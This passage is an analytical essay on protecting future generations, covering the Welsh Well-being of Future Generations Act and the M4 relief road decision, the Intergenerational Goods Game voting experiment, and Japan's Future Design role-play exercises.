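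Two officers check on these bodies. The Future Generations Commissioner advises them, and under section 20 of the Act may review how well they are protecting future people. The bodies must respond to the Commissioner's recommendations but need not follow them. The Auditor General examines whether the bodies apply the long-term principle when they set their objectives and take steps to meet them. Welsh ministers appoint and fund the Commissioner, who is supposed to hold them to account. The economist Calvin Jones puts the office's budget at £1.6 million a year, while the public sector it guides spends almost £30 billion.

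### The M4 relief road

The best-known decision under the Act was about a 23-kilometre motorway that the Welsh Government had proposed south of Newport to relieve congestion on the M4. The BBC (2019) put the cost at £1.4 billion. The road would have crossed the Gwent Levels, a protected wetland. After a public inquiry that sat for 83 days, the inspector recommended building it.

If we sort the main evidence by the Act's goals, it points in both directions.

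| Goal | Evidence about the road | Favours |
|---|---|---|
| Prosperous | At least sound value for money, and probably good | Building |
| More equal | Moderate benefits for lone parents and deprived groups | Building |
| Resilient | Substantial harm to protected wildlife sites | Not building |
| Vibrant culture | Permanent harm to a historic landscape | Not building |

Sophie Howe, then the Commissioner, opposed the road. She argued in *Proof of evidence* (Howe, 2021) that the Act creates a clear expectation that proposals will maximise their contribution to all seven goals, and that a new road was not in the best interests of future generations. But a road can't maximise its contribution to both prosperity and wildlife if the best route for one is bad for the other.

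The First Minister, Mark Drakeford, refused permission in June 2019. He gave two reasons in his decision letter, *Various Schemes and Orders in Relation to the M4 Corridor Around Newport* (Drakeford, 2019), and said that either would have been enough. His cabinet had decided in April that it could not afford the road, so approving it would only leave landowners uncertain. He also gave the environmental damage more weight than the inspector had.

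Drakeford discussed the Act's duties in a single paragraph, saying that refusing the road would not breach them and that they did not require him to approve one nobody was going to build. He didn't say that the duties forbade approval. The Future Generations Commissioner for Wales (2019) nevertheless welcomed a "brave decision", while the CBI, a business group, called it a "dark day for the Welsh economy", as reported in Building's *First Minister Mark Drakeford's decision is the latest hit*.

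The Act may have influenced the decision indirectly, by giving Howe a reason to intervene and by making long-term harm harder to ignore. But Drakeford accepted the inspector's list of advantages and disadvantages and weighed them differently. Since the Act assigns no weights to its seven goals, a First Minister who cared more about congestion could probably have approved the road and defended that decision under the same goals.

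### What changed and what nobody could enforce

Ten years after the Act passed, official reviewers found that it had changed how public bodies talk and plan more than it had changed results. The Auditor General, Adrian Crompton, wrote on the Audit Wales website that the Act "is not driving the system-wide change that was intended". The Future Generations Commissioner for Wales' *Future Generations Report 2025* lists free meals for primary pupils and the world's second-best recycling record as progress, but calls the level of poverty unacceptable. Derek Walker, Howe's successor as commissioner, says in the BBC's *Wales facing unrecognisable future, warns commissioner* that Wales is off target on health, climate and nature.

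It is hard to know how much of the progress to credit to the Act. Wales, for example, set legal targets for recycling in 2010, five years before the Act passed. Several witnesses, including Howe, told a committee of the Senedd (the Welsh Parliament) that progress is hard to attribute to the Act. The Senedd Equality and Social Justice Committee's *Fit for the Future?* (2026), the fullest review so far, describes progress as mixed.

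The committee spoke to nearly 350 members of the public and found few had heard of the Act. Many felt consultations were tokenistic. One said the council listened to people on minor things, "like picking benches for a park", but never on anything important. If public bodies don't listen to people who can complain, it is hard to be confident that they consider the interests of people who don't yet exist.

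The committee considered the failure to prevent problems the most urgent weakness. Walker had asked the government to set aside money for prevention that nobody could divert to immediate needs. The government refused. It argued that institutions should control their own budgets, and that prevention was hard to separate out because it should influence every decision. The committee rejected the second argument. One environmental coalition told the committee that about half of Welsh Government spending had been assessed as bad for the climate and nature.

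Nobody has yet used the Act to overturn a public body's decision. Caer Smyth, of Cardiff University, told the Senedd Equality and Social Justice Committee that courts might enforce some of its duties, such as the duty to take account of the five ways of working. But those duties are procedural, so a council that carefully considered the long term and then ignored it might still satisfy them.

The government says it deliberately chose not to give people rights they could enforce in court. Howe and Crompton also preferred encouraging cultural change to stronger enforcement, and some public bodies feared that stricter rules would replace collaboration with mere compliance. A commissioner for future generations can also keep her powers only as long as current voters tolerate them. Witnesses warned the committee about Israel, where the commissioner could delay legislation and politicians abolished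 the post after a single term.

Commissioners have used the section 20 power only twice, both times under Howe. Reviews are expensive, and a change in accounting rules stopped Walker from setting money aside for them. The committee recommended that the next government consider letting the Commissioner take public bodies to court, and that it review the whole Act by June 2027. Wales has since had an election, and the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales expects the new government to set new wellbeing objectives (*Cymru Can The Long View*, 2026).

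### Goals without a ranking

Stronger enforcement would not tell a court which of the seven goals matters most. The goals do settle some choices, since a policy that does worse on all seven than an available alternative is hard to defend. But we shouldn't expect this to happen often. Suppose we compare two policies, and each is equally likely to do better on any given goal, whatever happens on the others. One of them beats the other on all seven in only

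2 × (½)⁷ = 1/64

of cases. Real goals overlap, because poverty damages health, for example, so the true figure is higher. In the remaining cases somebody has to decide how much of one goal to give up for another. Counting how many goals each policy wins on doesn't help much. It treats a tiny gain in one goal as equal to a disaster in another, and with three policies it can go round in circles, as majority votes can.

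The Welsh Local Government Association, which represents councils, complained to the committee that the Act has no obvious tools for testing whether a decision advances the goals. There are national indicators of progress, but public bodies don't have to consider them when monitoring their own progress. The Institute of Welsh Affairs, a think tank, warned of "future-generations washing", in which officials use the language of the Act but carry on as before. This is easy to do because almost any policy serves at least one of the seven goals.

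An unranked list of goals can still improve decisions. A transport department that has to consider wildlife and the Welsh language may look for a route, or a bus network, that does better on several goals at once. The list is most useful while there are still options nobody has thought of, and of little use once all the remaining options sacrifice some goal.

World leaders agreed to a much broader list in September 2024, when they adopted the UN Declaration on Future Generations alongside the Pact for the Future. They promised to promote peace, human rights, the end of poverty, a healthy environment and the responsible use of technology, among other things. The Declaration has no rule for which promise should give way when two conflict. It also has no legal force, whereas Welsh public bodies have legal duties and two officers who check on them.

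The lack of a ranking probably made both texts easier to accept. A government that cares most about growth and one that cares most about forests can sign the same declaration, each expecting to interpret it differently. Their agreement is real, like that of the hedonist and the preference theorist who both want to cure disease, but we can learn little from it about what they would do if they had to choose.

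### The Intergenerational Goods Game

People can also fail future generations when everyone knows exactly what those generations want. Hauser, Rand and colleagues studied this in *Cooperating with the future* (2014), using a game about a shared resource. They paid Americans recruited online 50 cents each to take part, plus up to a dollar more depending on how the game went.

Each generation is a group of five people with a pool of 100 units, and each person can take up to 20. If the group takes 50 or fewer in total, the pool refills for the next group. If it takes more, all later groups earn nothing from the pool. After each generation, there is an 80% chance that another will follow.

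If every group takes 50 units, the groups together receive an expected 50 ÷ 0.2 = 250 units over the whole game, compared with 100 if the first group takes everything. But the first group gets only half of what it could have taken, and nobody can repay it. A selfish player should therefore vote to take everything, whereas in ordinary sharing games selfish players may vote for restraint because they benefit from the restraint of others.

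When people chose for themselves, they nearly always destroyed the pool. Only four of the 20 pools survived the first generation, two survived the second, and none survived the third. Yet 68% of players took no more than their fair share of 10 units, and in most groups a minority caused the destruction.

In another 20 games, the players voted. Each proposed an amount, and everyone received the median, or middle, proposal. If the five proposals are 10, 10, 10, 20 and 20, everyone gets 10 and the pool refills. Without a vote, the same five people would take 70 and destroy the pool. None of the 20 pools was destroyed.

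Voting also changed how much people asked for, with 88% of proposals being for 10 units or fewer. Someone willing to sacrifice only if others do can vote for restraint without worrying that others will take 20 units while she takes 10. We can separate this effect from that of the median rule by supposing that every player wants either 10 or 20 units and that groups form at random. The table shows the chance that a generation leaves a full pool under these assumptions.

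| | 68% want 10 units | 88% want 10 units |
|---|---|---|
| Free choice (all five must hold back) | 15% | 53% |
| Median vote (three of the five must) | 81% | 99% |

The voting rule accounts for most of the improvement, but the change in behaviour matters too. If 81% of pools survived each generation, only about a third would last five generations, compared with about 93% at a survival rate of 99%. A post on the Oxford Uehiro Centre's blog leaves open whether voting made people feel more responsible for the future or gave confidence to those who already did.

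### When the median vote fails

The median vote protects the future only if most voters want to protect it. If three of the five propose 20, everyone takes 20, however strongly the other two object. A cautious voter also has no more influence when a thousand future groups would be lost than when one would.

A majority for restraint is harder to find when people have to give up more. Hauser and colleagues also ran games in which the pool refilled only if the group took at most 40 units, or at most 30. Each ten-unit cut in the limit lowered the chance of saving a pool by about 15 percentage points. Each ten-point drop in the probability of a further generation lowered it by only about five points. The lowest probability they tested was 60%. At 40%, always taking 50 units would yield a total of only about 83 units on average, so someone who wanted to maximise the total for everyone should tell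 the first group to take all 100.

The vote also has to bind everybody. In one version, three players followed the median of their own proposals while the other two took whatever they liked. Hauser and colleagues used the players' decisions to simulate 10,000 games. After 15 generations, only 1.5% of the pools survived, compared with 84% when the vote bound all five players. They compare this to the Kyoto Protocol, the climate treaty that bound only some countries.

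Hauser and colleagues also report that, across 128 countries, more democratic countries tend to have more sustainable energy policies. This is much weaker evidence than the experiment. They controlled for income, inequality and several other factors, but democracies differ from dictatorships in many ways unrelated to how they count votes. Real voters also rarely know where the threshold is, and Hauser and colleagues expect this uncertainty to make people less cooperative.

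### Speaking for the future in Japan

Researchers in Japan have tried to persuade more people to care about future people. In their approach, called Future Design, some participants speak as though they belonged to a later generation. In its account of the *Future Design Research Center (FDRC)*, Kyoto University of Advanced Science likens this to an Iroquois practice.

In a 2014 laboratory test, 180 students at Kochi University of Technology formed 12 chains, each with five generations of three people. Each generation had ten minutes to choose between two options and divide the money. In the first generation, option A paid 3,600 yen and option B paid 2,700. Choosing A reduced both payments by 900 yen for every later generation in the chain. The first four generations would earn 9,000 yen in total if they all chose A, compared with 10,800 if they all chose B.

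In seven of the chains, one member of each group had to negotiate on behalf of later groups, although her own pay still came from the present group's money. These groups chose the sustainable option, B, 60% of the time (21 of 35), compared with 28% (7 of 25) in the chains without a representative. Among the other two members of each group, 54% ended up favouring B, compared with 28% of people in groups without a representative, so her effect went beyond her own vote.

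The representatives were not entirely reliable, since about 30% of those whose final view was clear favoured option A. The result also comes from only 12 chains. Each group could see what earlier groups in its chain had chosen, so the 60 decisions were not fully independent. The instructions told one person to argue for later groups, so some students may have chosen B because they thought the experimenters wanted them to.

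Towns have since used the method for real plans. Yahaba, in northern Japan, tried it in 2015 when drawing up a vision for 2060, and again in 2017. Osaka University reports that the town used it with residents in 2019 to prepare its main administrative plan, and that many participants came to see both the present and the future point of view. *Changes in perception and the effects of personal attributes in decision-making* (Hara, Naya and colleagues, 2023) describes four sessions, also in 2019, in which residents and officials of the city of Suita discussed an environmental plan. *Policy design and decision criteria for sustainable water supply* (Hara, Ikenaga and Arai, 2025) reports a later experiment with local policymakers on water supply.

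These exercises show that officials and residents are willing to take the role seriously. They can't yet show that playing it leads to better plans, because nobody can ask the people of 2060. Participants who imagine living then may also just give their present opinions more authority. An environmentalist, for example, will probably imagine descendants who are grateful for forests.

### From minutes to centuries

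In both laboratory games, the later generations were real people who arrived soon afterwards and wanted money, so the experimenters could measure exactly how well each group had treated its successors. The games are good evidence that many people will give something up for strangers who can't repay them, and that the rules for combining their choices can determine whether the sacrifice achieves anything.

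The laboratory votes provide much less evidence about choices whose effects last for centuries. A pool that survives 12 groups of online players has lasted only 12 short sessions, under rules the experimenters enforced. A real generation can repeal its predecessors' laws, as Israel's politicians did when they abolished their commissioner. Our descendants may also be richer than we are or have technology that replaces what we use up, and Hauser and colleagues acknowledge that their game leaves out both possibilities.

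The games also leave out the hardest questions about value. Chance or the experimenters' schedule determined whether another group would play, so no group's choice affected how many people came later or who they were. Climate policy and space settlement affect both. Someone speaking for future people in those decisions would have to know whether to ask for more people, fewer but better-off people, or none at all if some would live in agony. A total utilitarian and a negative utilitarian could both take on that role sincerely and make opposite demands.

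A median vote wouldn't resolve their disagreement, because it would only reflect the middle opinion among people alive now. If most of them wrongly thought that digital minds couldn't suffer, for example, the vote would restrain a cautious minority as effectively as it restrains a selfish one. The residents of Yahaba in 2060 will at least be able to say what they think of the town's plans, but people whom a policy prevents from existing can never say whether they would have wanted to live.
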